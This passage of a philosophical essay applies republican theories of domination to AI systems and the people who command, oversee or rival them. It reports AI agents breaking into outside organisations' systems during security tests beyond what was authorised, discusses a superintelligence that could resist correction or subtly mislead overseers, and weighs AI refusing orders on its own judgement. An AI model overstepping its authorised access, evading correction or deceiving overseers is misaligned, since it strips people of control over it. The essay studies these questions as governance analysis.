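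Lawmakers can also change what a law-following AI will refuse. The director of a private firm can't usually rewrite a statute, so an AI that the director couldn't retrain or fool would be a strong check on them. But a head of government with a loyal majority in parliament could have the law changed first and then give the order. Law-following AI therefore protects people better against dominium than against imperium. It would still refuse illegal orders from a president who couldn't get the law changed, which is the danger O'Keefe and colleagues emphasise.

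Scholars are still working out the proposal. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises three days of discussion among more than forty researchers in law, computer science and related fields, but doesn't claim they reached a consensus.

### A system whose developer sets the refusals

Now suppose the director rents the system from a developer who has trained it to refuse certain orders, and the director can't overrule this. Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes something similar in its rule against helping anyone concentrate power illegitimately. A lawful act can still be illegitimate, so a model that followed the constitution might refuse a head of government who had just changed the law to suit himself, though it would have to judge for itself what was legitimate.

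The director now fails the Can Do test, but the developer may pass it. If the developer can send the system an update that makes it cut people off, the developer dominates the residents just as the director used to. The residents may know even less about the developer than they did about the director.

The developer may only be able to remove the refusals, with no way of giving the system orders. Cutting a resident off then takes two decisions, and who has power over her depends on what each of them wants:

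- If the director wants to cut her off and the developer won't allow it, the developer has power over her, since a change of mind by the developer would be enough.
- If the developer would allow it and the director doesn't want to, the director has power over her, for the same reason.
- If neither wants it, neither has power over her alone.

This case is like Simpson's story of the masters who need a partner, but with two masters instead of three. When neither wants to harm the resident, Lovett and Pettit would ask whether the two could easily combine. The director and the developer have a contract, know how to reach each other and could agree on a plan in one phone call. Either would take a risk by proposing it, but they are much closer to being a capable team than two random neighbours of the woman who jogs in the park.

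If a thousand firms rent the same system from one developer, and each firm has millions of people within its reach, one decision by the developer could remove the protection of all those people at once. No single decision could do this if each firm owned and trained its own system.

Anthropic's constitution raises the same issue, because Anthropic wrote it and trains Claude on it. Claude may refuse an order from Anthropic today, but Anthropic could train a later version that wouldn't. A single executive couldn't do this if the staff who run the training would refuse, so part of the check comes from people inside the company. Because the constitution is public, outsiders would notice if Anthropic openly dropped the passage about seizing power, but they might not notice if it quietly trained a model differently.

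Reputation may restrain a developer too. Pettit allows that the law doesn't have to provide all the protection, because social norms, the wish for esteem and the prospect of being shunned can sometimes be enough to keep a richer or stronger person from using a power. A developer that would lose most of its customers by removing the refusals has a strong reason to keep them. But the threat of losing customers deters only changes they can find out about, and it has to outweigh even a very large offer from a government or a rich director to make an exception.

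Some republicans want the affected people themselves to hold the check, and the residents have no say in a developer's rules, though the developer could give them one. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, mentions research in which rules the public deliberated on guided AI behaviour as effectively as rules written by experts. Residents who helped write the rules would have some control over the system, provided the developer couldn't drop the rules afterwards.

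### A system that nobody can alter

To remove this last worry, the makers might seal the system. They would choose which orders it refuses, and after that no one, including the director and the developer, could change those choices. The makers would have power over the residents only while they were choosing.

Whether the residents are free then depends on the system itself. If it can only carry out permitted orders and refuse the others, it works like a lock on a bank vault, and nobody dominates the residents through it. If it could decide to cut people off but doesn't because it thinks this would be wrong, it is a kindly master that no one can dismiss. Pettit's exception would apply only if the system, like the man with the fear of heights, were unable to act on such a decision.

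Sealing also means that nobody can correct mistakes. If the makers forgot to forbid some harmful order, or the system wrongly classed half the town as fraudsters and refused to reconnect them, the residents might be cut off for years. They would not be dominated, since no agent would be keeping them cut off at will. But they would be free in the republican sense only in the way that flood victims are, and they would still be badly off.

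A system that follows current law can't be fully sealed, because parliament can change its behaviour by passing a new statute. To keep parliament out, the makers would have to fix a list of rules when they sealed the system, which brings back the hard-coding that O'Keefe and colleagues want to leave behind. Rules that nobody can change go out of date, but if somebody can change them, residents have reason to ask who controls that person. Most republicans would still prefer rules that somebody can change, since they already accept powers such as a central bank's when someone can hold the bank to account.

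### Whether a friendly superintelligence would still be a master

A system that refuses on principle and that nobody could defeat is close to what the philosopher Robert Sparrow warned about in 2023. Some researchers hope to make any future superintelligence, meaning an AI far cleverer than people, friendly to us. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI research, once remarked that if we were lucky it might keep us as pets. Sparrow thinks that this would be bad even if the owner were kind. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out his argument like this:

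1. We should want to be free.
2. People who want to be free should also want to avoid being dominated.
3. A friendly superintelligence would dominate us, so anyone who wants to avoid domination should hope that none ever exists.
4. So we should hope that no friendly superintelligence ever exists.

The third step relies on Pettit's theory. Such an AI could interfere with our choices whenever it liked, even if it never did. Sparrow considers several ways we might avoid being dominated. An AI that interfered only for our own good would still be a dictator, though a benevolent one. It might ask what we wanted and listen to the answer, as a good government does. But citizens can overthrow a government that stops listening, and we couldn't overthrow a superintelligence. Our freedom would be safe if the AI *could not* act against our interests, but Sparrow doubts that we could build such a thing,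 and he isn't sure that something with such fixed desires would count as an agent.

Luck replies by putting God in the AI's place. He uses Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and therefore perfectly good. Such a God could interfere in our choices without our control, and we could neither overthrow him nor look him in the eye as equals. Luck argues that each of Sparrow's reasons applies to God as well, so if Sparrow is right, we should also hope that God doesn't exist.

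People who want God to exist will find this hard to accept, and Luck offers them a way out by rejecting the first step. He thinks we should want to be "optimally free", which means as free as we can be while something could still interfere when it should. In one future he imagines, humanity grows decadent and sets out to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten its comforts, and a friendly AI that can't act against our interests lets it happen. In another, the AI can act against our interests and stops us. Luck says the second future is better, even though its AI dominates us. He also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should have some dominating power over their children, because children couldn't get adequate care and intimacy without it.

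Luck agrees with Sparrow that God or a friendly superintelligence would dominate us, but disagrees about how bad that would be. His reply therefore gives the director's residents no reason to think that a very good AI would leave them free, though it might give them a reason to put up with being dominated.

The story about the aliens is also weaker than it looks. Republicans don't count attacking other people as a basic liberty, because not everyone could exercise it at once, so stopping the attack needn't take away any freedom worth having. The story shows that we might want something to be able to stop humanity from attacking, but not that it should be able to stop us from doing everything else. A superintelligence that could prevent a war against aliens could presumably also close any resident's bank account, and only its own judgement would stop it from doing so. Luck himself says he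 isn't particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to have such power.

A republican who doesn't already want God to exist can accept Luck's conclusion about God. The comparison is a problem only for people who are sure a perfectly good master would be welcome, and even they might think an AI company is less likely than God to get it right.

### Contesting a system that far outperforms its overseers

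Sparrow's argument concerns an AI that nobody has put under control, while Rost considers one that people have tried to control. Rost imagines a superintelligent system with a limited job, such as checking that countries keep a treaty. Human institutions can suspend, replace or dissolve it, and must regularly renew its mandate. Rost also assumes that the system at least tries to do its job.

Rost argues that this arrangement would still dominate people, comparing it with a central bank. Legislators can watch the inflation figures, question the bank's head at hearings and appoint someone else. If one of these methods works badly, another can make up for it. All three require legislators to be able to judge, with help from their own economists, whether the bank is doing well. If the overseen agent is far more able than its overseers, they can no longer judge its performance, and all three methods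 get worse together. The overseers keep their legal right to override it, but they may not know when to use that right or be able to enforce their decision.

Rost, who runs an organisation that studies how to govern advanced AI, makes a conceptual argument. It seems right that a law letting people switch the system off doesn't constrain it if it could resist. Rost considers how such a system might still accept correction. It might have been built to value correction, or physical barriers might hold it, though nobody has shown how to do either at that level of ability. It might also work out for itself that accepting correction was wise. On Pettit's standard, this wouldn't free anyone, because the system could later work out the opposite.

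The part about judgement is less convincing. People can often contest a decision without understanding the reasoning behind it. A patient can refuse an operation without knowing any medicine, and a resident whose bank account has vanished can demand it back without following the system's reasoning. Overseers would have much more difficulty if the system misled people subtly, since nobody might notice. They would also struggle with refusals. If the system declined to reconnect a resident because it had concluded that this would break the law, a court that couldn't follow its reasoning might be unable to tell whether the system was right.

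### When agents act without orders

A refusal that protects people is different from a failure to obey. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had broken into outside organisations' computer systems during security tests, going beyond what anyone had authorised. Someone might find this reassuring, reasoning that a director whose system doesn't reliably follow orders has less power over the residents.

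But a system can go beyond its orders and still carry them out. Suppose the director's system botches one order in twenty, at random. The director could still cut a resident off 95% of the time on the first try and more than 99% of the time within two. The resident would also risk the system doing something to her account that the director never asked for. Random failures wouldn't protect her, because the system would have to fail when someone orders it to harm her.

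Republican theorists would describe the extra risk differently depending on whether the system is an agent. If it isn't, harm that no one ordered resembles storm damage, although the residents could still blame whoever connected the system to their banks. If it is an agent and could choose to harm them, they may have a second master in addition to the director.

OpenAI and Anthropic responded by pausing some of their training or testing, which they could do because they still controlled their systems. Nobody could do this with a sealed system. The access that lets a developer correct a dangerous agent may also let it train away the agent's refusals, but the two powers can be partly separated. Someone who can only switch the system off can stop it from harming the residents but can't order it to. This works as long as the banks can run without the system. If they can't, whoever holds the switch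 could cut off all ten million residents at once.

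## How oversight of the principal changes the verdict

A court, a regulator or the residents themselves could have the power to block the director's orders, even if the AI obeys every order that isn't blocked. Republicans agree that an effective outside check removes domination, but, as Lovett and Pettit note, the three republican accounts of control differ on whether the check must be held by the affected people (directly or indirectly) or by others who make common cause with them, or whether effective law is enough.

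Suppose the director's country forbids anyone to close a bank account without a court order and enforces this well. On all three accounts, the law helps a resident who can vote. The foreigner whose savings are in a bank the system can reach has no vote there. If effective law is enough, she is as safe from the director as any resident. If she must share in controlling the power, she is not as safe, because a legislature she has no say in could repeal the law next year.

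Suppose instead that a consumer association in her own country can block any order against her. On the account that accepts allies, this protects her. But if the association were all that kept the director from cutting her off, its leaders could expose her by changing their minds. She would depend on their goodwill unless she could replace them or the law obliged them to act. So control by allies seems to protect her only if it also meets the condition set by one of the other two accounts.

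Law alone isn't enough either. Ingham and Lovett hold that any republican theory must make freedom depend on popular control over at least some officials, but not necessarily all. They say legal limits or social conventions will often suit judges and central bankers better. On this view, a law that residents didn't write can protect them from the director, as long as they have some control over the people at the top who could change it.

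### When a check comes too late

The philosopher Andreas Schmidt distinguishes kinds of control by when they take effect. Preventive control stops interference before it starts, abortive control ends it while it is under way, and responsive control deals with it afterwards, for example by punishing the culprit. He also distinguishes direct control, which the affected person exercises herself, from indirect control, which she exercises through someone else. A bank customer has direct preventive control if the bank can close her account only after she confirms it, and indirect responsive control if she has to ask a court for damages afterwards.

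Schmidt also argues that control is weaker when it costs more to use. Suppose a resident has the right to sue the director, but a lawyer costs €5,000 and her account holds only €2,000. Suing would cost more than she could recover, so a director who knows this can close her account with little fear of being sued. She may not even be able to hire a lawyer, because the money she would pay with is in that account.

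Control that responds only after the fact does little to protect people from a system that acts in seconds. If the director cut off all ten million residents in one night, and each case took a judge one hour, a thousand judges working 1,500 hours a year would need almost seven years to hear them all. Some losses would be permanent even if the courts were quick. A resident whose phone was cut off in the week before an election would lose the chance to campaign, and restoring her service a month later wouldn't give it back.

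The prospect of punishment can still protect people in advance. In Ingham and Lovett's model, a powerful person interferes with someone's choice when the value they place on stopping it exceeds the cost to them of interfering. Their example is a man who could hold someone captive in her house but would go to prison for years if he did. Only a deranged person would want this enough to accept the sentence, and Ingham and Lovett think we can usually ignore the possibility that someone has such preferences. They therefore count the law as a sufficient constraint on him. They reject the stricter view that we may never ignore a possible preference, since even a friend could in principle want something that badly.

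We can split the cost into the effort of interfering and the expected punishment, so that

*c* = effort + (chance of punishment × size of the punishment).

Interfering takes the director almost no effort, so with a 10% chance of losing €20 million as punishment, *c* is about €2 million. A director who would gain €3 million by silencing a journalist would go ahead, and such a preference isn't deranged. It would take a much larger penalty, or much better detection, to make the preferences that lead to interference rare enough to ignore.

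A director who planned to use the system against the police and the courts as well would expect no punishment if the plan succeeded, so *c* would reflect only the risk of failing. Punishment also does little to deter someone already facing ruin or prison. It therefore works best against limited abuses by people who expect the courts to survive. To prevent the worst abuses, the residents need somebody who can stop an order before the system carries it out.

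### An order that needs three of five overseers

Suppose a new law requires the system to ignore any order to cut someone off unless the director and at least three of five overseers approve it. Each minimal coalition able to interfere then consists of the director and three overseers. There are ten such coalitions, because three overseers can be chosen from five in ten ways.

On Simpson's view that groups can have a power before they form, the residents now have ten masters instead of one. The number of possible coalitions also grows as oversight gets stricter. If the law required five of nine overseers to agree, there would be 126 minimal coalitions, although the director would find it harder to win over five people than three. This suggests that counting possible coalitions is a poor way to measure domination.

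Lovett and Pettit would instead ask which of the ten coalitions could act as soon as its members wanted to. The overseers already have a meeting and a vote, so they have the common plan that random neighbours of the jogger lack. But they may lack the shared knowledge that the others would go along with an abuse. If an overseer who suggested cutting off a critic could expect a colleague to report it, none of the ten coalitions is a capable team, and none dominates anyone. But if the director and three overseers are old friends who know that they would back one another, that coalition is already organised and dominates the residents.

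The Can Do test, which holds everyone else's will fixed, shows when one person has the power alone:

- If three or more overseers would approve whatever the director asked, the director has as much power as before the law.
- If the director wants to cut a resident off and exactly two overseers would agree, each of the other three has power over her, because one more vote is enough.
- If at most one overseer would agree, nobody can cut her off by changing their own mind.

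The law's effect depends on what kind of people the overseers are and what they are told to do. If they may approve an order for any reason they like, the director and the overseers together resemble the nine-member board that dominates people even when all its members are decent. To prevent this, the law would have to limit the grounds for approval, require each vote to be published and let a court overturn it.

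The overseers must also judge separately. Suppose each would approve a bad order one time in ten, independently of the others. The chance that at least three of the five approve it is then about 0.9%. If all five rely on the same summary, written by the director's own system, and one time in ten that summary fools them all, the chance rises to 10%. Rost's worry about checks that weaken together applies here. A majority vote can also be less reliable than a single overseer. If each would independently approve a bad order 70% of the time, the panel would approve it 84% of the time.

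An approval rule can also give the overseers a power of their own. If reconnecting someone needed three approvals as well, any three overseers could keep her cut off by refusing, even if the closure had been a mistake. It would be safer to require several people to approve a closure and let any one of them reverse it.

### Oversight as it stood in December 2026

We can judge an oversight arrangement by whether it can stop a command, whether the principal can remove it, and whether it is accountable to the people affected. The arrangements below are meant mainly to reduce dangers such as biological weapons or AI systems that act against their developers, so they might work well and still do little for the director's residents.

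| Arrangement | Can it stop a command? | Can the principal remove it? | Does it answer to those affected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pause pledge, 2023 to February 2026 | No, it covered development and release | Yes, and Anthropic did | No |
| Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic | No, but some can publish what they find | Yes, since the arrangement is voluntary | Only through publicity |
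| The White House accord | No | Yes | No |
| Illinois's audit law | No | No | Indirectly, through the state's voters |
| The EU's powers over AI models | Not a single command, but the European Commission can have a model withdrawn | No | Indirectly, for people in the EU |

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, says that Anthropic originally pledged to pause developing and deploying its models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of capability. It dropped this pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive saw little sense in promises that bind one company while its competitors race ahead.

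That could be a good reason, since a pause might make everyone less safe if less careful companies took the lead during it. But the episode also shows that a company's promise to itself does little to remove domination. On Pettit's standard, it is like a director's private vow never to use the system, because whoever made the promise can also end it.

The promise did more to constrain individuals inside the company. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees. An executive who wanted to drop a rule would need the board to agree. Such a requirement can stop one person from dominating others through the company, as long as the board would refuse, but it can't stop the company itself.

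The policy still commits Anthropic to delay development if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. In April, Anthropic (2026) gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the choice of reviewers. This makes it harder for management to pick friendly reviewers, but the reviewers comment on reports and don't approve commands.

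In October 2026 Anthropic began giving staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what outside evaluators and the company understand about its systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic can't veto their findings, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public.

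Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic also chooses its evaluators, and CNA reports that experts see this as a threat to the evaluators' independence.

Rost treats an institution as accountable if outsiders can see what it does, if it has to justify itself to them, and if they can penalise it. METR makes it much easier for outsiders to see what a company does. It may also help to make the company justify itself, since the company will probably want to answer a critical report. METR can't impose a penalty beyond the damage a report does to the company's reputation. If METR found that an executive could use a model against anyone they chose, it could tell the public, and a legislature might then act.

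METR could also miss some abuses. It doesn't have access to customer data, so if the director were a customer renting a model from Anthropic, the evaluators might not be able to read the director's instructions.

On 29 September 2026, six technology companies signed a one-page accord with President Trump. According to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies voluntarily agreed to adopt internal controls, set up a team to check that the controls work, and undergo outside review. The president called this "self-policing".

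By December the companies that signed the AI accord had set dates for most of it. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December they agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. They committed to set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and aim to have an independent committee of each board meet by then to review compliance.

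Even if the companies meet every deadline, the accord may not help the director's residents. CNA describes controls that monitor whether models are aligned and keep them from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. These controls protect people from an AI that acts without orders, but the residents are in danger from an AI that follows the director's orders. The controls could even strengthen the director's power over the residents by making the system more reliable. A board committee might help if it also reviewed what executives told the system to do, but the director's firm could still leave the voluntary accord at any time.

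Illinois law makes audits a legal duty, so a company it covers can't end them by rewriting its own policy. That is an advantage over the accord. But audits are still mostly responsive, because they examine what a company has already done or whether its procedures look sound. If the company can choose and pay its auditor, it may also be able to replace a strict one with a lenient one. The law would help the residents most if it required auditors to check who can give the system orders. An auditor who found that one person could act alone might then warn the residents before that person did.

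The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information from a developer, test a model itself, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can't opt out of these powers while they sell models in the EU.

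The Commission could order a model's withdrawal to stop an abuse already under way, but only after learning of the abuse and deciding to act. A director who needed to give only one order, at night, would have completed the abuse by then. The Act also doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it gives citizens least protection against their own governments.

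Anthropic's policy recommends a measure for the whole industry that would protect the residents more directly. Once AI can automate the work of large research teams, Anthropic thinks developers should probably restrict what employees can do with internal tools, "up to and including the company’s CEO". But it says it can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations alone. Its own plan for that stage is to log all critical AI development activities and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour, including by insiders. Logs help to catch someone who has abused a system, and might stop them partway, but they wouldn't by themselves prevent the first abusive order. The person who commands the AI that reads the logs might also be the person the logs are meant to catch.

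### Who controls the overseers

Suppose the director's country sets up a regulator that can block any order. The residents no longer depend on the director alone, but they now have to ask who controls the regulator. If a court does, the same question arises about the judges, and each new overseer seems to need another.

Giving each overseer a narrow power makes the problem smaller. A regulator that can only block closures can't cut anyone off, so the residents have less to fear from it than from the director. But it could demand favours from the director in return for approving a court-ordered closure, or stop the bank from freezing a thief's account, so somebody still has to be able to correct it.

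Checks can also run in a circle, with a court reviewing the regulator, legislators approving the judges, and voters electing the legislators. This avoids an endless chain of overseers, but it may fail if the government ignores the court and cancels the election. Pettit therefore relies on citizens' readiness to resist, by protest, civil disobedience or, in the end, revolution. Simpson explains that if citizens could influence the government only with its permission, it would be "a law to itself".

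According to Lovett and Pettit, citizens have this ability only if everyone knows that people who protest government abuse can expect many others to back them, actively or passively. This condition may fail where the authorities intimidate people, or where citizens care too little about politics to join in. It is more likely to hold where several institutions share power, civic groups watch the government, and people remember successful protests they can copy.

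The regress is supposed to stop here because a people that can resist its government needn't be able to gang up on one of its members. A person can expect support for calling a protest against a cancelled election but condemnation, often from the same civic groups, for urging the public to ruin a particular neighbour. So the people can be a capable team against the government but only a potential team against an individual.

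This reply is convincing for a citizen chosen at random, but less so for a member of an unpopular minority. Like the racists in the café, the citizens of a racist democracy might be ready to back one another against some of their neighbours as well as in defence of their elections. Where that is true, the citizens, who are the last check in the circle, themselves dominate the minority, and it isn't clear who inside the country could correct this.

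Schmidt's point about the burden of exercising control also applies. Revolution is about the most burdensome form of control, and people who would have to risk their lives to use it have weak control. Pettit can reply that citizens rarely need to go that far if the government is anxious not to provoke them. A government that expects a general strike after a cancelled election may never try to cancel one. But this deterrent works only while the government thinks resistance would do it serious harm.

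### When the state commands an obedient AI

A government with an obedient AI may have much less to fear from resistance. Officials who refuse its orders and workers who strike can no longer stop it, because the AI can do their work.

Suppose a government gives way once 30% of the work that keeps the country running stops. If people do all of this work, 30% of them have to strike. If AI does half of it, 60% of the remaining workers have to strike. Once AI does more than 70%, the government can survive even if every remaining worker strikes.

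Protest also becomes more dangerous. Police who can arrest 1,000 people a day can arrest half of a crowd of 2,000, but only 1% of a crowd of 100,000. People are therefore safer in large crowds, and each person who joins makes it easier for others to join. But if a system can identify everyone who attends and close 100,000 bank accounts as easily as one, a person in a huge crowd runs the same risk as a person in a small one.

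Finally, the system could stop people from finding out that others would support them, which Lovett and Pettit's conditions for resistance depend on. A government that controls the phone network could disconnect the first few organisers before anyone heard from them. It could also fill public discussion with invented supporters, so that each of its real opponents felt alone. The director could do the same to residents who tried to organise against the firm, but they could still ask the state for help, which citizens can't do when their own state is the principal.

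If resistance would fail, a republican has to change the verdict on the state even if nothing else changes. When a government loses a fair election and leaves office peacefully, but could have stayed without anyone being able to remove it, the voters got their way by its permission. On Pettit's view, they were already dominated before the election, and the next government would dominate them too if it inherited the system. Someone who measures freedom by the probability of interference might disagree if the country's politicians had very strong habits of respecting elections.

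Resistance may never have been as strong as this argument assumes. Many governments already have armies that could defeat an unarmed crowd if the soldiers obeyed, so citizens have often depended on soldiers' unwillingness to shoot. With an obedient AI, a government no longer has to wonder whether its orders will be followed.

A constitution could restore part of this uncertainty by dividing the power to command the system. It might require the head of government, a court and a parliamentary committee, each holding a separate key, to approve any order against a citizen. As with the five overseers, this works only if the three wouldn't readily collude and none of them can get the system altered. It matters who employs the engineers, because a head of government who could order them to remove the other two keys would already have the power to command the system alone.

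A republican could also try to protect the conditions that make resistance possible. If the system immediately published every order it received, in a form the government couldn't suppress, citizens would learn of an abuse at the same time and know that others had too. The law could also reserve some essential work for humans, so that workers could strike. This would make public services more expensive, and voters might not see why they should pay for a power they hope never to use.

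Citizens might also look abroad for help. Lovett and Pettit mention that international institutions might control states, but set the possibility aside. Treaty inspectors could check who can command a government's system, and other countries could threaten sanctions if one person gained sole control. The citizens would then depend on foreign governments they do not control for part of their freedom. This would be little protection under the account of control that requires the affected people to hold the check. It might be enough under the other two accounts if the treaty bound those governments to act.

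All these safeguards are easier to set up before the state has the system than afterwards. A government that can already defeat resistance can also refuse to share its keys, publish its orders or admit inspectors, and citizens would have to rely on its goodwill to regain control.

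## How rival principals with comparable systems change the verdict

Suppose that no court or regulator oversees the director, but the head of a rival firm commands an equally capable system. The two might restrain each other, as hostile armies sometimes do. Whether this would free anyone from domination depends on how equal power affects the two rivals and how it affects everyone else.

### Whether equals can dominate each other

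In the 1990s Pettit argued that equal power can prevent domination. If X can interfere with Y in one way and Y can interfere with X in another, each can punish the other for interfering. Neither can interfere with impunity, so neither dominates the other. A society can therefore reduce the total amount of domination, not just distribute it more fairly.

Pettit is more cautious about this "strategy of reciprocal power" in his 1997 book. Ideally, everyone could defend themselves against any interference, and nobody would be dominated. In practice, people can usually only punish interference afterwards, and punishment, or a credible threat of it, is itself interference. Arming the weak therefore reduces domination but doesn't end it. Pettit prefers constitutional protections. Kelly's (1999) review of the book lists these as the rule of law, a division of powers, a bill of rights and limits on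 what majorities can change, together with procedures for contesting official decisions.

Andreas Schmidt's *Domination without Inequality?* (2018) takes the doubt further by imagining a Wild West town where everyone is such a good shot that whoever fires first almost certainly kills. There is no law, and nobody avenges the dead. Everyone has equal power, yet each person is alive only because nobody has decided to shoot them. Schmidt calls this *mutual domination*.

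Nuclear deterrence differs from the Wild West because the victim can strike back. The threat of retaliation gives each side's leaders a very good reason not to launch, but unlike armour, it can't stop a missile already in the air. The citizens of each country therefore still depend on the other country's leaders to act on that reason.

Schmidt concludes that if everyone owns a gun, each person is exposed to the will of every other owner, and that a law taking most guns away may free people more than a law handing them out equally. The same reasoning applies more strongly to systems like the director's. Suppose each of the ten million residents had one, with only a one-in-a-million chance of using it against somebody in a given year. About ten people would use theirs each year, and the chance of a year without any attack would be about 1 in 22,000.

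Defenders of gun ownership can reply that people may need guns where the state itself is the problem. During the American civil rights movement, some black activists kept guns because the local police wouldn't protect them from white attackers, and this seems to have helped nonviolent campaigners. Disarming everybody would have been better, but nobody with the power to do that offered to. So reducing power is better than equalising it only if the people who are already dangerous lose power too.

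### MacRae's case that domination needs inequality

Callum MacRae thinks the Wild West is dreadful but contains no domination. MacRae (2024) argues in *Does domination require unequal power?* that dropping the requirement of unequal power forces theorists to give up much of what they say about domination. They could no longer describe it as servitude, mastery or the denial of equal status, because nobody in the Wild West is anyone's servant or inferior. They would also lose their account of what is wrong with the kindly master and the benevolent despot, since inferior status seems central to both. Finally, MacRae thinks they could no longer claim that domination is always objectionable, at least on the face of it.

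Two climbers roped together seem to support that last point. Each could kill the other, and it would be strange for either to complain about this. But they chose the rope and can untie it at the bottom, whereas nobody in the Wild West can opt out of the risk of being shot.

MacRae's claims about status are less secure than they look. The people of the Wild West would fail Pettit's eyeball test, because they have excellent reason to fear one another. Contrary to MacRae's claim, they would also still feel pressure to ingratiate themselves when power is equal, since everyone has reason to be very polite in a town where any offended stranger can kill you. Equal power does remove the one-sidedness, in which one person bows and the other enjoys it.

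Schmidt cares about whether a person controls what others can do to them, while MacRae cares about whether anyone is above them. In a later discussion of prison inmates with equal power over one another, Schmidt writes that "Simple power equality does not guarantee good republican control." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy long matched MacRae's view, listing an imbalance of power as part of the basic idea of domination. Since a revision in September 2025, its opening definition has mentioned only unconstrained, unjust power.

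Kolodny would describe the town without using the word "domination". Its people have equal power, and if they also have equal regard for one another, nobody is subordinated. They could still complain that nothing protects them from being shot.

MacRae acknowledges that his argument doesn't refute Schmidt's definition and only shows what one must accept to keep it. Those implications matter less than one might expect when there are rival principals, because the two definitions differ only in how they classify equals. Most people would have no system of their own and would be far weaker than every principal, so Schmidt and MacRae would agree about them.

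### Two principals who protect only themselves

Suppose principals A and B have comparable systems and a resident, C, has none. A and B could each cut off anyone, including each other, and neither cares what happens to C. If either attacked the other, the victim's system would survive and retaliate, doing the attacker more damage than any sane person would accept.

Under the Can Do test, A has power over B, because if A decided to close B's account, the account would close, and B's retaliation would come only afterward. B has power over A for the same reason. This is mutual domination in Schmidt's sense, but MacRae would say that neither dominates the other. On Ingham and Lovett's account, A and B are adequately protected from each other if only a deranged person would accept the retaliation.

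C gets nothing from this. If A decided to cut her off, nothing would stop A, and nobody would punish A afterwards. The same is true of B, so C now has two dominators instead of one. If each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of cutting her off in a given year, her yearly risk rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 500.

A second director can make C's position worse in a way that the odds don't show. With only one, she could at least stay connected by doing as she was told. Now A may threaten to cut her off if she keeps working for B's firm, while B threatens to cut her off if she leaves. Whatever she does, she will anger one of them, and the threat they pose to each other doesn't help her.

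On the other hand, rivals sometimes compete for people's loyalty, and A might treat customers better if they could leave for B. But this helps C only if she can get out of A's reach. Closing her account with A's firm wouldn't be enough, because A's system can get into her new bank too.

### Two principals who also protect C

Suppose A and B would each block the other's attack on C. If A ordered the system to close C's account, B's system would stop the order before it took effect, and A would do the same to B. Neither can cut her off alone, so both fail the Can Do test. This is a large improvement on having one director or two indifferent ones.

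But the test holds B's will fixed, and C's safety depends on B's will. If A is eager to cut C off and only B stands in the way, B could let it happen just by changing their mind. As with Simpson's slave and his kind masters, the protector then has power over C and the aggressor doesn't. Someone could object that B would only be standing aside, not interfering, but a guard who opens the gate because he wants the mob to get in has done something to the people inside.

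Like *Domination without Inequality?*, *Domination and enforcement* raises this worry about protection. It asks whether a state could free people who would otherwise be at one another's mercy. In an ideal society without a state, everyone is well motivated and nobody interferes. The paper argues that a state could improve on this only by giving people *unconditioned* control, meaning control that doesn't depend on whether those who might dominate them are willing to go along with it. It concludes that no state can do this, so the case for having a state depends on how badly people actually behave.

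If that is right, C should demand less of A and B. Almost everyone's safety depends on other people's will, so it would be unfair to condemn B's protection for a weakness that courts and police share. But some protectors are clearly more dependable than others, and C can reasonably ask how many people would have to change their minds before she was exposed, and how hard that would be for them. If B is her only protector, one person's change of mind would expose her, and a bad mood might be enough to cause it.

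B's reason for protecting C also matters. If B does it out of kindness, C depends on that kindness lasting. The protection may last longer if B does it because A would grow stronger by taking over C's town, since B then has a reason to protect C whatever B feels about her. But that protection covers only what B cares about. B might work hard to stop A from seizing a port and do nothing when A closes one troublesome journalist's account, which is the kind of interference republicans want C to be protected from.

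To stop A's order to close C's account, B's system has to monitor her bank from the inside, and a system with that kind of access could probably close the account itself. A's system then needs to be there too, to stop B. This can be a good arrangement, since each system checks the other, but a bank that wants protection from two dangerous people has to let both of them in.

C would be better off if she had some say. Kelly's review of Pettit mentions John Rawls's idea of a "just consultation hierarchy", in which everyone is represented and can contest official decisions without having democratic rights. Kelly thinks such a society would appear to guard against domination. A and B could give the residents hearings of this kind, with a duty to answer their complaints. But if A and B could ignore their own answers or abolish the hearings, the residents could only petition them. To have control,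 the residents would need something A and B couldn't take back, such as a court that could disconnect either system.

Adding more principals has opposite effects depending on whether they protect C. If nobody protects her, each of four principals dominates her. If each of the other three would usually block an attack by A, the attack succeeds only when all three stand aside. If each would stand aside one time in five, independently, A would succeed 20% of the time against one rival and less than 1% of the time against three. But rivals who talk to one another will not decide independently, and they could make a deal.

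### Two principals who collude

A and B might agree to leave each other alone, including in how they treat the residents. The Can Do test holds each one's will fixed, and each is now willing to let the other do as they like. Either can therefore cut C off alone, so she again has two dominators. A and B gain from the deal because they no longer need to worry about each other.

A and B might prefer to divide the residents between them. If C falls in A's share, A can cut her off and would stop B from doing so. She again has a single dominator, as in the original story, but A is better protected from outsiders than the director was. Great powers have often divided the world into spheres of influence like this, and the smaller countries have rarely welcomed it.

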